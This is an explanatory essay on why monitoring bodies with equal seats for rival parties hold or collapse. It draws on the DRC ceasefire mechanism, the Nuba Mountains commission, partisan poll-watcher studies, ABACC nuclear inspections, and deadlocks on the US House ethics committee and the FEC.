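# Joint monitoring bodies with equal seats for rival parties: why they hold and why they collapse

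## What is a joint monitoring body with equal seats?

A joint monitoring body is a standing body that checks whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it, and that draws some or all of its members from those parties. Armies use such bodies to monitor ceasefires, and states use them for arms treaties. Coalition partners in a government, or an employer and a union, sometimes set up similar committees to monitor their own agreements. Rival developers of artificial intelligence have also proposed joint oversight.

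Many of these bodies use parity, meaning that each rival party gets the same number of seats, whatever its size or strength. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), a state of more than a hundred million people and the rebels who hold part of its east each send three officers to the team that inspects their ceasefire. Parity conflicts with ordinary ideas of fairness because the parties under suspicion help judge the case. Rivals still choose it, mostly because at least one of them would refuse anything else.

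### What the body does, and what it leaves to others

People often use "monitoring" for any of four separate jobs: gathering information, making a finding, settling a dispute and enforcing. A body may have the power to do only one of them.

If a drone hits a village during a ceasefire, collecting the wreckage and talking to witnesses is gathering information. Monitoring, in the strict sense, is watching continuously for whatever may happen. Verification is the narrower task of testing a specific claim against evidence, such as a claim that a battery of heavy guns has left a town. *Ceasefire Verification and Monitoring*, a training note from the Public International Law & Policy Group (PILPG), which advises peace negotiators, assigns verification to a small team, normally of military specialists. Monitoring often needs a much larger force, which can include civilians from the places where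 the fighting happened.

Once the evidence has been collected, somebody has to make a finding, which is a formal statement of whether a violation occurred. A finding is a decision, so good evidence does not guarantee one. Members who have all seen the same wreckage may still fail to agree on what to write.

The side that launched the drone may also admit the strike and argue that the agreement allows self-defence. The parties then disagree about what they promised, which they cannot settle by examining the wreckage. They need to negotiate or turn to an arbitrator.

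Enforcing means penalizing the violator, for instance through sanctions or the loss of aid. A body with equal seats is badly placed to do this, since the violator would have to vote for its own punishment. PILPG assumes that every ceasefire suffers violations, and it gives monitoring the more modest aim of restoring compliance before an incident causes the whole process to collapse.

### Why rivals choose equal seats

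If a monitoring body has four members from one side and three from the other, and decides by majority, the side with four can convict its rival whenever it likes and always acquit itself. The side with three has no reason to join, because it gets almost nothing from its seats yet must still open its bases to inspectors who answer to the enemy. Equal seats remove this objection because, with three members each, neither side has a majority unless someone from the other side votes with it.

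Each side could instead monitor the other on its own. States with satellites do this constantly, using satellites and other sensors that arms controllers call "national technical means" because they work without the other side's cooperation. But satellites cannot see inside a warehouse, and most rebel movements have none. Each side also sees evidence that the other collected alone as just another accusation.

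Neutral outsiders sometimes do all the monitoring, but PILPG lists several problems with this arrangement. When the parties take no active part, they may stop treating the ceasefire as their own responsibility, which weakens the monitoring and can put the monitors in danger. International missions are expensive, and the governments behind them are likely to withdraw them when fighting reaches the monitors, which is when information matters most. If the monitor is also mediating, an honest report of a violation might wreck the talks.

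PILPG also warns that parties left to themselves tend to prefer narrow agreements and limited monitoring, and to leave out matters such as the protection of civilians. Outsiders usually want broader agreements and more monitoring, so the practical choice is often a mixture in which the rivals hold equal seats and outsiders have some role.

Equal seats give each rival access and a veto. Its own officers visit the other side's positions, see the evidence first hand, and can object before the body releases a finding. A commander who distrusts every foreign diplomat may still believe his own officers. PILPG also says this shared work builds trust, but warns that a rushed or imposed mission can turn into a system of blame that hardens hostility.

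A ceasefire can give rival parties equal seats on its monitoring body but unequal duties. PILPG's *The Ceasefire Drafter's Handbook* (2013), which draws on a comparison of more than 200 ceasefire agreements, finds that obligations tend to reflect bargaining power and that states usually keep their arms while rebels give theirs up. Almost every obligation in Uganda's 1994 Gulu ceasefire fell on the rebels of the Lord's Resistance Army. The 1994 ceasefire over Nagorno-Karabakh was an exception, imposing identical terms on Armenia, Azerbaijan and the territory's own army. Equal seats may therefore be the only equal terms a weaker party gets. They are a real concession for a government, because sitting down with rebels as equals looks much like recognising them.

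### The main forms

Parity fixes the balance between the rivals and leaves open who else takes part.

| Form | What the addition changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal seats only | Nothing: the rivals agree or the body does not act | Military Armistice Commission, Korea, 1953, with five officers from each side |
| Equal seats with a neutral chair | Someone outside both camps runs the meetings, and can break a tie if the rules grant a casting vote | Egypt–Israel Mixed Armistice Commission, 1949, with three members from each side and a United Nations officer presiding |
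| Equal seats with outside observers | Outsiders without a vote see who blocks what, and can apply pressure elsewhere | Ceasefire Oversight and Verification Mechanism, DRC, 2025 |
| Equal seats with additional civilian members | The body gains local knowledge, and its balance depends on who picks the civilians | Joint Monitoring Committee, Myanmar, 2015 |

A neutral chair is a presiding member who belongs to no party. Neutral chairs and observers are both third parties, meaning any state, organisation or person outside the rivalry who observes, chairs, inspects or guarantees. The *Handbook* says third parties make it politically more damaging to undermine a peace process, but will probably promote their own diplomatic interests as they do so.

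The rules of procedure matter as much as the division of seats. Under a consensus rule, a decision passes unless at least one party objects, so a party can let it through by staying silent and need not vote in favour.

A quorum is the attendance a body needs before it may act. In a club or a company, it keeps a few members from deciding for everyone. Where a joint body's quorum requires both parties, it also lets either party block a decision by staying away, as effectively as by voting against it.

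The default outcome is what happens under the rules if the body decides nothing. Suppose one side asks to inspect an arms depot and the members split evenly. If the rules allow inspections unless the body stops them, the inspection goes ahead. If inspections need the body's approval, a party with something to hide can block them by disagreeing.

### The Congo ceasefire mechanism

The body that the DRC's government and AFC/M23 agreed to create in October 2025 has most of these parts. AFC/M23 combines the Alliance Fleuve Congo (Congo River Alliance) and the March 23 Movement, an armed group. It took the two largest cities in eastern DRC in early 2025. Independent en Español's *Un año después del acuerdo de Trump, continúan los combates* reports that Rwanda denies backing the rebels, despite evidence from United Nations experts.

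The two sides had already promised a permanent ceasefire in Doha, Qatar, in July 2025. The text, available as Initiative for Equality's *Annex 2. Doha Peace Accord DRC and M23 19 July 2025 FR* (2025), bans all attacks, hate propaganda and attempts to change positions by force, and promises a joint body to monitor the ceasefire. On 14 October the parties signed the agreement for that body, the Ceasefire Oversight and Verification Mechanism, with Qatar, the United States and the African Union as observers, according to *Congo's Government, Congo River Alliance Sign Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification Mechanism* (2025) from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

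The New Times, a newspaper in the Rwandan capital, Kigali, reported the equal seats, quoting the signed document. Kigali is not a neutral place to report on this war from, but the inspection team later had three officers from each side, which is consistent with the report.

That team is a second, lower tier. The coordinating body is the International Conference on the Great Lakes Region (ICGLR), an organisation of the region's states that already ran an inspection service, the Expanded Joint Verification Mechanism (EJVM). PressAfrik's *RDC* explains that the ICGLR binds only states and could not take in an armed group directly. The parties therefore created an enlarged version, the EJVM+, that includes the rebels. A Zambian general heads it, with an Angolan colonel as deputy, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *DR Congo deploys ceasefire monitoring team to Goma as fighting continues*. The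 UN peacekeeping mission, MONUSCO, provides transport and logistics. The Congolese arrangement thus mixes two of the forms in the table, with outside observers on the upper tier and neutral leadership on the lower.

The EJVM+ gathers information and sends weekly reports upward. The oversight body decides whether an attack or a troop movement was a breach. The next step is vague. In the passage quoted by The New Times, the mechanism is to "take necessary measures with the concerned parties", which suggests that it needs their cooperation to act.

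allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2025), the fullest account of the terms, adds the procedure. Any member may report a suspected violation, and the report must reach the EJVM+ within 72 hours. (The Eastleigh Voice later described 72 hours as the limit for investigating, a far harder deadline to meet in a war zone.) No decision is valid unless both parties are present. The body continues until it has secured full compliance or until both parties agree to dissolve it.

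### What it has done since

The body was due to hold its first meeting within seven days of its formation. On the seventh day after the signing, a rebel spokesman accused the government of trying to drive his movement from its positions before the body could start work. According to allAfrica, he said the movement was recording every violation and would submit its records once the body was formed.

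The parties approved the terms of reference only on 2 February 2026. They also tasked MONUSCO with sending a first monitoring mission "in the coming days" to Uvira, a city the rebels had left, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026). The memorandum that put the EJVM+ into operation did not come until April, according to Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on Progress Between the Representatives of Government of the Democratic* (2026). The government's three officers reached rebel-held Goma on a UN flight on 12 July.

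The first EJVM+ verification mission, to Minembwe in the highlands of South Kivu, began on 24 August, 314 days after the signing. The Institute for Security Studies, a South African research organisation, reports in *Will monitoring of eastern DRC's 'ceasefire' improve compliance?* that the rebel withdrawals from Uvira and the nearby plain had gone without neutral verification. The institute was sceptical even though it wrote the analysis under a European Union contract to strengthen the ICGLR, the organisation behind the inspections. The EJVM+ covers a ceasefire between two parties in a war that also involves Burundian and Rwandan troops and many militias, few of which consider themselves bound by it. It is short of money and of people who can investigate drone strikes. The ceasefire also has no clear lines or buffer zones, so inspectors have no agreed map for checking complaints of an advance.

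Meanwhile, the fighting continued. UN experts reported that all parties had breached the peace terms (Mcmakin, *UN experts report widespread peace deal violations in eastern Congo*, 2026). In October the Front for the Refoundation of the Nation, a new movement led by former president Joseph Kabila, replaced AFC/M23 and took over its rights and obligations in the Doha process (allAfrica, *Rwanda*, 2026). In early November the new movement reaffirmed the ceasefire to the head of MONUSCO and warned that it would respond to attacks (allAfrica, 2026).

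That same week Congo's defence minister called for new energy in the EJVM+, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa*, which suggests that the body was not fully active. By early December rebel forces had taken the town of Luvungi and were advancing on Uvira, Independent en Español reported. The Minembwe mission does not seem to have made any findings public.

This is weak evidence against parity itself. A neutral mission would have faced the same militias and the same shortage of money, and the ICGLR's legal difficulty caused some of the delay. The record does not establish that either side stalled on purpose.

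But the terms would have let either side do so. A joint inspection team needs officers from both parties, and then safe passage from whoever controls the road. The Institute for Security Studies worries that relying too much on armed groups' consent could damage the team's neutrality and discourage people from speaking to it freely. Yet without that consent there would have been no joint team, because each side joined on the understanding that nobody could overrule it.

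The clause on dissolution prevents either party from abolishing the mechanism alone, but either can still disable it by staying away from the meetings. The mechanism would then continue to exist, with its observers and its Zambian general, but could not take a valid decision.

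## How can inspectors chosen by the rivals establish facts both sides accept?

When officers from rival armies inspect a shelled village together, each has a reason to slant the report. The usual remedy is a neutral inspector, but economists have worked out conditions under which two biased inspectors can do as well.

### Why opposed partisans can reveal the truth

Suppose a ceasefire requires army A to pull every heavy gun out of a town. Army B complains that four guns remain, one in each of four walled compounds. In fact, two of the compounds hold one gun each and the other two are empty.

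Assume for now that each side can hide evidence but cannot fake it. B wants a high number in the finding, so it photographs both remaining guns and their serial numbers. This proves that at least two guns remain, and B cannot prove a higher minimum. A wants a low number, so it opens both empty compounds, which proves that at most two guns remain, and A cannot prove a lower maximum. Together, the evidence establishes the true number, two, even though neither army was trying to be honest.

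The same reasoning works for any number of guns. Call the true number *n*. B proves a minimum *b*, which cannot exceed *n*, and A proves a maximum *a*, which cannot fall below *n*. As long as the finding lies between *b* and *a*, and rises and falls with them, each side does best by moving its own bound all the way to *n*, whatever the other does.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied a decision-maker who depends on verifiable information from people with a stake in the outcome. If the decision-maker is naive or badly informed, competition among those people does not generally reveal all the relevant information. It is more likely to do so when their interests are sufficiently opposed, as they are over the guns.

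A shrewd and well-informed decision-maker may not need competition. If only A is present, the decision-maker can assume the worst case that A has not disproved. A must then open both empty compounds, because the decision-maker will assume that any shut gate hides a gun. But this works only if the decision-maker knows what A could have shown. A may keep a gate shut to hide a gun or because there is a minefield behind it. An inspector who cannot tell which will either miss violations or find against a party that complied. An officer from B helps because he knows which gates to ask about.

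B's officer also has a motive to search A's compounds, even without a bonus for doing so. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) compared one investigator who searches for evidence on both sides of a question with two advocates who search for one side each, when pay depends on the decision that follows. If the lone investigator finds strong evidence for both sides, the findings cancel out and the decision is the same as if he had found nothing. He would lose the reward for his first finding by making the second, so he has little reason to search for both. An advocate avoids this problem because he searches for only one side. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of this model, allows pay to depend on the information as well as the decision, and still finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

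In each of these models, a separate decision-maker listens to the partisans and then decides. On a joint monitoring body, however, the partisans often vote on the finding themselves, and the listener is someone outside the body, such as a mediator, a donor or the superiors of the officers who saw the guns.

### When nobody can check the claim

Inspectors also hear a lot of testimony they cannot confirm. For example, a villager may say the guns fired on Tuesday night, while the gunners say they were asleep.

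*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) considers a harder case, in which a decision-maker consults two experts one after the other. Both know more than the decision-maker, and either may mislead. The paper proves that no equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing, reveals the whole truth. Consulting both experts is still always worthwhile if their biases run in opposite directions, but never if they run in the same direction.

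They also found that a longer debate with a right of rebuttal may bring out everything. For a monitoring body, collecting one written statement from each side is therefore a weaker procedure than letting the officer who spoke first answer the officer who contradicted him.

In the 1999 version of the paper, Krishna and Morgan concluded that "a cabinet of extremists is of no value". If an officer would accuse the enemy of shelling whether or not a shell fell, his accusation carries no information, and an equally automatic denial from the other side adds none. So the rivals must be opposed, but not completely. It is usually enough that neither wants the ceasefire to collapse over an attack that never happened. If they don't share even that interest, only physical evidence is useful.

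### Forgery, unequal access and mutual silence

The example of the town with two guns assumed that nobody can fake evidence. Without that assumption, B's soldiers could drag a wrecked barrel into an empty compound overnight and photograph it. B would then have evidence of at least three guns, while A, which had shown the compound empty the day before, would have evidence of at most two. One side would be lying, but the photographs alone would not be enough to tell which.

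A joint visit makes forgery harder. If officers from both sides enter the compound together, write down the serial number and seal the gate, anyone who later forges a record has to contradict one that his own side signed.

Evidence can deter violations even if it can be forged. In *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, Sanchirico modelled a regulator who bases fines on the evidence a party presents, where the cost of producing that evidence depends on how the party behaved. If a violator has to spend far more than an honest party to produce the same paperwork, violating is no longer worthwhile. Sanchirico argued that evidence nobody can falsify is unlikely to be the best choice even when it is available. In the town, a daily log of gun positions would fit his model, because an army that has really moved its guns can keep one with little trouble, while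 a cheating army has to invent a consistent story for months.

Unequal access can make a joint finding wrong even when both sides have the same number of seats and all the evidence is genuine. If side A controls the road into a town, side B's officer may wait at a checkpoint for four days while A tows one of its guns into a wood. When he arrives, he can prove the presence of only one gun, and A has no reason to correct him, so the joint finding records one gun.

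The hardest failure to notice is a bargain in which each side keeps quiet about the other's violations. Suppose B has also broken the ceasefire, by leaving mines on a road it promised to clear, and that each side loses 10 points when the body finds against it and gains 4 when the body finds against its rival. If both report what they know, each ends up with 4 − 10 = −6, whereas each gets 0 if both stay quiet. Either could gain 4 points by reporting alone, but the other would retaliate at the next meeting, so both keep quiet. The deal is attractive whenever being caught hurts a side more than catching its rival helps.

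Both officers are now biased towards silence, and Krishna and Morgan found no benefit in consulting two experts biased in the same direction. The people harmed by the bargain, in this example the villagers who use the mined road, have no seats.

### Party observers at polling stations

This is hard to test on ceasefires because nobody can observe the same ceasefire both with and without one side's inspectors. Elections allow a much better comparison. Many countries let rival parties send observers to watch the voting and the count, but the parties rarely have enough people to cover every voting table, so some tables have observers from several parties, some from one and some from none.

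Argentina also assigns voters to tables within a school by the alphabetical order of their surnames. Results should therefore be nearly the same across a school's tables, and if a party consistently does better at tables where it has an observer, the observer probably caused the difference. Casas, Diaz and Trindade (2017), in *Who monitors the monitor?*, used this design to study the 2011 national elections. Having an observer at a table raised a party's own vote count there by 1.5% on average, so a party that would have won 100 votes got 101 or 102. For some parties the increase was as much as 6%.

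The working-paper version of Casas, Díaz and Trindade (2015) used signed record sheets from 31,350 tables in 4,166 schools in Buenos Aires province. The governing party had observers at 90% of the tables, and a left-wing workers' coalition had them at only 1.7%. In a crude comparison, a party's vote share was about 20% higher where it had an observer, mostly because parties recruit observers where they already have supporters. Comparing tables within the same neighbourhood or school cut the estimated effect to 1.2% in that draft.

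Having the only observers at a table made a large difference for one party, former president Eduardo Duhalde's Frente Popular. In the draft's estimates, its observers added 1.9% to its vote when other observers were present and 6.7% when they were alone.

The likely mechanism is theft of ballot papers. In Argentina each party supplied its own papers, which lay in piles inside the voting booth. Anyone could take a rival's pile, and only the rival's own observer was responsible for replacing it. Casas and colleagues found that observers had no effect on turnout, which counts against ballot stuffing, since stuffed ballots would raise recorded turnout. They did find about 3% more blank votes at tables where the governing party had an observer, as one would expect if some voters could not find the paper they wanted.

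These results don't show who was cheating. If ballot theft was common, an observer who stopped it made the count more accurate, and the distorted results were those from tables where his party had no observer. Casas and colleagues suspected at least some illegitimate influence by observers, because the effect vanished in municipalities with many registered organ donors, their measure of civic spirit. But a town with more civic spirit would also have fewer thieves for an observer to deter. Either way, a party gains votes at tables where it has an observer and loses them where only its rivals have one. Casas and colleagues recommended either an equal presence of biased observers or only unbiased ones.

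Ascencio and Rueda (2019), in *Partisan Poll Watchers and Electoral Manipulation*, also found that parties in Mexico did better where they had a representative. They concluded that parties tend to send representatives where they expect their opponents to send theirs, which suggests a largely defensive purpose. But the representatives may also have taken part in the manipulation they were there to prevent. Mexican officials read voters' names aloud, which lets a party's representative keep track of who has come to vote. Turnout was higher where representatives were present, and Pardo, in *The Effect of Partisan Poll Watchers in Presidential Runoff Elections*, takes the Mexican findings as evidence that parties were buying turnout.

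Pardo's own study of Peru is the best test of parity, because a runoff has only two parties and each polling station has observers from neither side, only one side, only the other, or both. The study uses the runoffs of 2011, 2016 and 2021, and its main comparison includes more than 258,000 polling stations.

| Observers present | Change in the margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the winning party's | 0.31 towards the winner |
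| Only the losing party's | 0.38 towards the loser |
| Both parties' | 0.01 towards the loser, indistinguishable from zero |

*Changes are relative to polling stations in the same school with no party observer, as estimated by Pardo.*

A shift of 0.3 or 0.4 points sounds trivial, but the 2016 and 2021 elections each had a national margin of about 0.2 points. (Coverage was never so lopsided that the whole country would have shifted by that much.)

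Peru uses a single official ballot paper listing both candidates, so nobody can steal one party's pile. Observers mostly argue about doubtful ballots, such as those marked on the candidate's photograph instead of the party's logo. Where both sides had observers, the count took 1.27 minutes longer, on an average of about 38 minutes, and the share of ballots rejected as invalid fell by 0.08 percentage points. Pardo found no sign of extra turnout or of blank ballots that someone had filled in.

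This is close to the situation in the theory. The two observers want opposite things, the ballot is in plain view on the table, and the decision is made by poll workers whom the electoral office has drawn from that room's voters. When both observers are present, neither has the advantage it would have alone.

That does not show that the count was correct. Polling stations with no observers had the same average margin as those with two. The fall in rejected ballots may mean that the observers restored votes the poll workers had wrongly thrown out. It could also mean that each side let the other's doubtful ballots through, much like the bargain over guns and mines. Pardo acknowledges that he cannot tell whether observers corrected errors or introduced new ones.

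Paraguay gives party representatives more power, because they count the votes themselves. By law, the three largest parties in the legislature each get one seat at every polling table, and other parties get none. In *Getting a Seat at the (Electoral) Table*, Duarte and Carrizosa (2024) compared the registered teams with the signatures on the tallies from 21,211 tables in the 2018 elections. More than a third of the registered poll workers had not served, and their replacements came mainly from the two biggest parties, the Colorados and the Liberals. The third party lost many of its seats on election day.

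Duarte and Carrizosa estimated that partisan poll workers cut an opposing party's vote share by up to 1.1 percentage points and raised their own party's by up to 0.7. They found that parties assigned poll workers partly according to where their supporters voted, even within one school, so this comparison needs more statistical correction than the Peruvian one. The effects were larger in the proportional races, where small parties ran alone, than in the races for president and governor, where small parties often joined a large party's coalition and had its poll workers on their side.

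Duarte and Carrizosa also relay accounts from press reports and interviews of Colorado and Liberal poll workers dividing up the votes of parties with nobody at the table. The evidence is anecdotal, but a columnist who had voted for a small indigenous party found that the official result for his table gave it zero votes. The law at the time required officials to discard the paper ballots after the election, so nobody could recount them. The Colorados and Liberals were fierce national rivals with equal seats at that table, but they shared an interest in taking a third party's votes.

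### ABACC, where neighbours inspect each other's uranium

Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear facilities since the early 1990s. These inspections have continued for decades, while a vote count is over in an evening, and they cover a subject that governments guard much more closely.

By the 1980s Brazil and Argentina had each secretly developed a way to enrich uranium. Enriched uranium can fuel reactors or, if enriched further, be used in a bomb. Neither country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main global agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1991, after several years of presidential visits and technical exchanges, they promised each other to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes, and they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to check that both kept the promise.

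Two Argentines and two Brazilians sit on the commission that governs ABACC, the two countries' nuclear inspection agency. A secretariat in Rio de Janeiro runs the inspections, and its top post alternates between an Argentine and a Brazilian. Argentine inspectors check Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones. Most are nuclear specialists whose employers at home release them for a mission, during which they answer only to ABACC. Inspectors therefore come from the country with the most to fear from a hidden programme, and they probably know from their own work where an operator could hide something.

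The work resembles a stock audit. Inspectors take the plant's opening stock of nuclear material, add what has come in, subtract what has gone out, and compare the result with what is there. The difference, called "material unaccounted for", is rarely zero, because scales are imperfect and some uranium sticks to the pipes. Inspectors therefore ask whether it is bigger than measurement error can explain. They weigh containers, send samples to laboratories, and check seals and surveillance cameras. An Argentine and a Brazilian who weigh the same cylinder should get the same answer, which is the kind of evidence Milgrom and Roberts assumed.

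ABACC carries out roughly a hundred inspections a year.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations system's nuclear inspectorate, checks the same material. It signed an agreement with the two countries and ABACC in December 1991 that took effect in 1994. The two agencies usually inspect together and share some equipment, but each must reach its own conclusion.

The IAEA's presence matters most as a check against Argentina and Brazil keeping quiet about each other's irregularities. The two have often been on the same side in nuclear diplomacy, resisting outside pressure on their programmes. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1995 and Brazil only in 1998, and both have long declined the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which would give inspectors wider access to places where a state has declared no nuclear material. With so much in common, they might prefer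 to overlook each other's irregularities, but they cannot easily do so while the IAEA is taking the same measurements.

Inspection can also expose secrets. Brazil regards the design of its centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium, as valuable commercial and naval technology, so it put panels around them at its plant in Resende. Inspectors can still learn a lot without seeing the centrifuges by comparing the amount of uranium that goes in with the amount that comes out, since the two should match.

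Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235. Suppose a plant takes in 100 kilograms, enriches its product to 4%, and leaves 0.3% in the waste. The uranium-235 going in must equal the uranium-235 coming out, so the product must weigh 100 × (0.711 − 0.3) ÷ (4 − 0.3), or about 11 kilograms, and the waste about 89. If the scales show 89 kilograms of waste but only 8 of product, about 3 kilograms of product are missing. The inspector can detect this from weights and samples taken outside the panels.

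This method would miss an operator who fed in undeclared uranium and drew off the product through a hidden pipe, because the declared quantities would still balance. In 2004 the IAEA pressed for a fuller view of the centrifuges at Resende, and Brazil refused. They agreed that inspectors could see the surrounding pipes and valves, which an operator would have to alter to cheat, while the centrifuges stayed covered to protect the secret Brazil cares about. Inspectors can also arrive unannounced, which leaves an operator little time to disconnect anything.

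Neither ABACC nor the IAEA has publicly reported that Argentina or Brazil diverted nuclear material. Because the IAEA reaches its conclusions separately, leniency between the neighbours' inspectors is a poor explanation for this record, at least for declared material. How much of the record ABACC caused is harder to say, because Argentina and Brazil were already reconciling when they created it. An agency that began in the middle of an arms race would have faced a harder test.

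### Mixed teams in the Nuba Mountains

The Nuba Mountains commission began during a war between Sudan's government and the Sudan People's Liberation Movement (SPLM), the main southern-led rebel movement. The two sides had fought since the 1980s over the mountains, which lie in South Kordofan, then the centre of Sudan. In January 2002, after Swiss and American mediation, the government and the SPLM's Nuba branch signed a ceasefire for the region while the war continued elsewhere.

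A Joint Military Commission supervised the ceasefire, with equal numbers from the two parties and a Norwegian general as neutral chair. A typical field team put a government officer, an SPLM officer and an unarmed foreign monitor in the same vehicle, and they lived in the same camp between patrols. Travelling together prevented unequal access. A checkpoint that let the team through let both officers through, and neither could reach the scene first and rearrange it.

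When someone reported a troop movement or a blocked road, the nearest team drove out, questioned people and tried to settle the matter on the spot. It referred cases it could not settle to the commission's headquarters near Kadugli, the regional capital. Working locally let the officers reach the evidence while it was fresh and witnesses could still point it out. The two rival officers could also answer each other face to face, much like the rebuttal in Krishna and Morgan's model. The foreign monitor heard the same witnesses and had no part in any deal between the two officers.

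The two sides did not return to open fighting in the mountains while the commission was there. They first signed the ceasefire for only six months but kept renewing it. Relief supplies reached areas that the war had cut off, and many displaced people went home. The commission handed over to a United Nations peacekeeping mission in 2005.

Other factors also helped the ceasefire hold. The government and the SPLM were negotiating a national peace agreement from 2002 and signed it in January 2005, so both had reasons to keep the region quiet. The United States was pressing them hard, and foreign governments paid for the vehicles and helicopters. The ceasefire also covered one region and two parties with recognisable commanders, whereas the Congolese inspectors face a war with many militias and no agreed front line. But the mixed teams were in the field within months of the ceasefire, before the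 national talks had produced much, and an incident that each side reported only to its own headquarters could have restarted the fighting at any point in those three years.

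## How does an evenly divided body reach a decision?

In the Nuba Mountains, cases that field officers could not settle went to a headquarters where the two sides also had equal numbers. If the members there split evenly too, the result would depend on the voting rule and the default outcome.

### One complaint under four rules

Suppose a ceasefire monitoring body has three members from each of two armies, A and B. Army B complains that army A is hiding a heavy gun in a walled compound and asks the body to rule that A has violated the ceasefire. Joint inspectors have followed fresh tracks to a locked gate.

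Under a consensus rule, A can block a finding by objecting, even if it has no good explanation for the tracks. It can also offer to let the finding through if B drops a different complaint. But any finding that does pass is credible, because A's own officers allowed it.

Under majority voting, B needs four votes out of six, so it has to win over one of A's officers. If all three stay loyal, the vote is 3–3 and the complaint fails, as it did under consensus. If each of A's officers decides independently and has a one in ten chance of voting against his own army, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, compared with 10% if a single head of delegation decides for all three. A can remove the difference by ordering its officers to vote together.

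The exact wording of a majority rule also matters, because absences can change the result. If only votes cast count and one of A's officers is ill, B wins by three to two. Requiring four votes regardless of attendance prevents this, but then each absence has the same effect as a vote against.

A neutral chair with a casting vote can break the 3–3 tie, so neither army can block the complaint alone. Both have to persuade the chair, who becomes the separate decision-maker that Milgrom and Roberts assumed. But when the chair breaks a tie, an outsider has overruled one of the armies. Armies that foresee this will contest the choice of chair, and a chair who fears a walkout may prefer not to vote.

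Under binding arbitration, either side may take a complaint to an outside arbitrator if the body does not decide it within a fixed time. One side can still block this if it has to consent to the referral or help choose the arbitrator. The Allies' 1947 peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania had this weakness. Each provided for a commission with one member from each side and a third whom the UN Secretary-General could appoint if the sides failed to agree on one. The three governments refused to name their own members, and in 1950 the International Court of Justice advised that the Secretary-General could not appoint the third member in that case.

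| Rule | Who can block B's complaint | Default outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | A | No finding, and the gate stays locked |
| Four votes out of six | A, if its officers vote together | No finding, and the gate stays locked |
| Neutral chair with a casting vote | The chair, but neither army alone | No finding, if the chair declines to vote |
| Binding arbitration | Nobody, if B can refer the case alone and an outsider can fill an empty seat | The arbitrator decides |

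A body can also reverse the default, so that inspectors may open the compound unless four members vote to stop them. A then needs one of B's officers to vote with it to keep the compound closed.

### The House ethics committee's quarrel over ties

American politicians fought over this kind of reversal in 2005. The ethics committee of the US House of Representatives, then officially the Committee on Standards of Official Conduct, handles complaints against House members. It had five Republicans and five Democrats, while other House committees give the majority party more seats.

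Until the end of 2004 the rules favoured an investigation. Roll Call's *Mollohan Hits Rules Changes* (2005) explained that one began automatically if the chairman and the ranking member, who leads the minority party's side, had not agreed by the deadline on how to dispose of a complaint. Either leader could instead put the question to the full committee, where an investigation needed a majority, but public debate tended to overlook this exception. A 5–5 vote in the full committee meant no investigation, but it did not dismiss the complaint.

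In January 2005 the Republican majority changed the default so that a complaint would lapse after 45 days unless most of the committee had voted to investigate. Alan Mollohan, the ranking Democrat, called this the "Automatic Dismissal Rule" when he moved to repeal it, according to the Congressional Record (2005). Another opponent, whose speech appears in Vote Smart's *Rules of the House*, warned that half the committee could now bury any complaint. A united party could already stop an investigation of one of its own members by forcing a vote, and the new rule also let it end the case for good by waiting out the 45 days.

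NBC News' *House rolls back ethics rules changes* reported Speaker Dennis Hastert's defence that a tie should not leave members in limbo. His concern was reasonable, because an unresolved complaint damages an innocent politician and gives opponents campaign material. But the timing looked partisan, because the committee had admonished Tom DeLay, the Republican majority leader, in 2004, and his travel was now attracting new scrutiny.

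The Democrats responded with a deadlock of their own. The committee needed at least one Democratic vote to adopt its rules before it could start work, and they withheld it. In mid-April the new chairman, Doc Hastings, offered to allow 90 days instead of 45. According to Roll Call's *Ethics Logjam Rolls On* (2005), he also offered Mollohan a "gentleman's agreement" that no complaint would lapse without a vote. These offers would have left the rule in place, and the Democrats held out. Two weeks later the House restored the old procedure by 406 votes to 20. Roll Call's *GOP Relents on Ethics* (2005) described the Republicans as backing down under scrutiny.

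The Democrats probably won because this deadlock hurt the majority party more. While the House had no working ethics committee, nobody could clear DeLay, and the newspapers kept writing about him. Without that publicity, the Republicans could have left the committee idle. Even after the vote, the two leaders argued for weeks over whether Hastings could make his chief of staff the committee's staff director.

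Both parties had been fighting over how a case started. The committee also needed a majority to issue any report on a member's conduct at the end of a case (U.S. House of Representatives, 2007). A tied vote on the finding therefore still protected an accused member, whichever default applied to the investigation.

A later proposal used different thresholds for different stages. The Special Task Force on Ethics Enforcement's *Report of the Democratic Members* describes an outside board on which any two members can open a review. The board must finish within fixed periods, and if it ties at the end, it sends the case to the ethics committee marked "unresolved". The deadlines also meet much of Hastert's objection by limiting how long a House member can remain in limbo. The House created a version of the board in 2008.

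### The Federal Election Commission and the four-vote rule

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which Congress created after the Watergate scandal to enforce campaign finance law, has used the same voting rule for decades. Nearly every step in a case needs four votes, and one party may hold at most three of the six seats. The FEC is close to a joint monitoring body in which Republicans and Democrats check each other's campaign finances, except that the president nominates the commissioners and they do not formally represent their parties.

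The commission's non-partisan lawyers read each complaint and the reply to it, then recommend what to do. The commissioners first vote on whether there is "reason to believe" that somebody broke the law. Four yes votes only allow an investigation. Without them, the commission gathers no further evidence, so a tie can prevent anyone from finding out whether the accusation was true.

A 2012 complaint against the coal company Murray Energy alleged that its chief executive had pressed employees to give to Mitt Romney's presidential campaign, partly by threatening their jobs. The FEC's lawyers recommended an investigation, but three commissioners voted against it and it never took place, according to *Dysfunction and Deadlock* (Ravel, 2017). Ann Ravel, then a Democratic commissioner, blamed a bloc of three Republicans for this and many similar outcomes.

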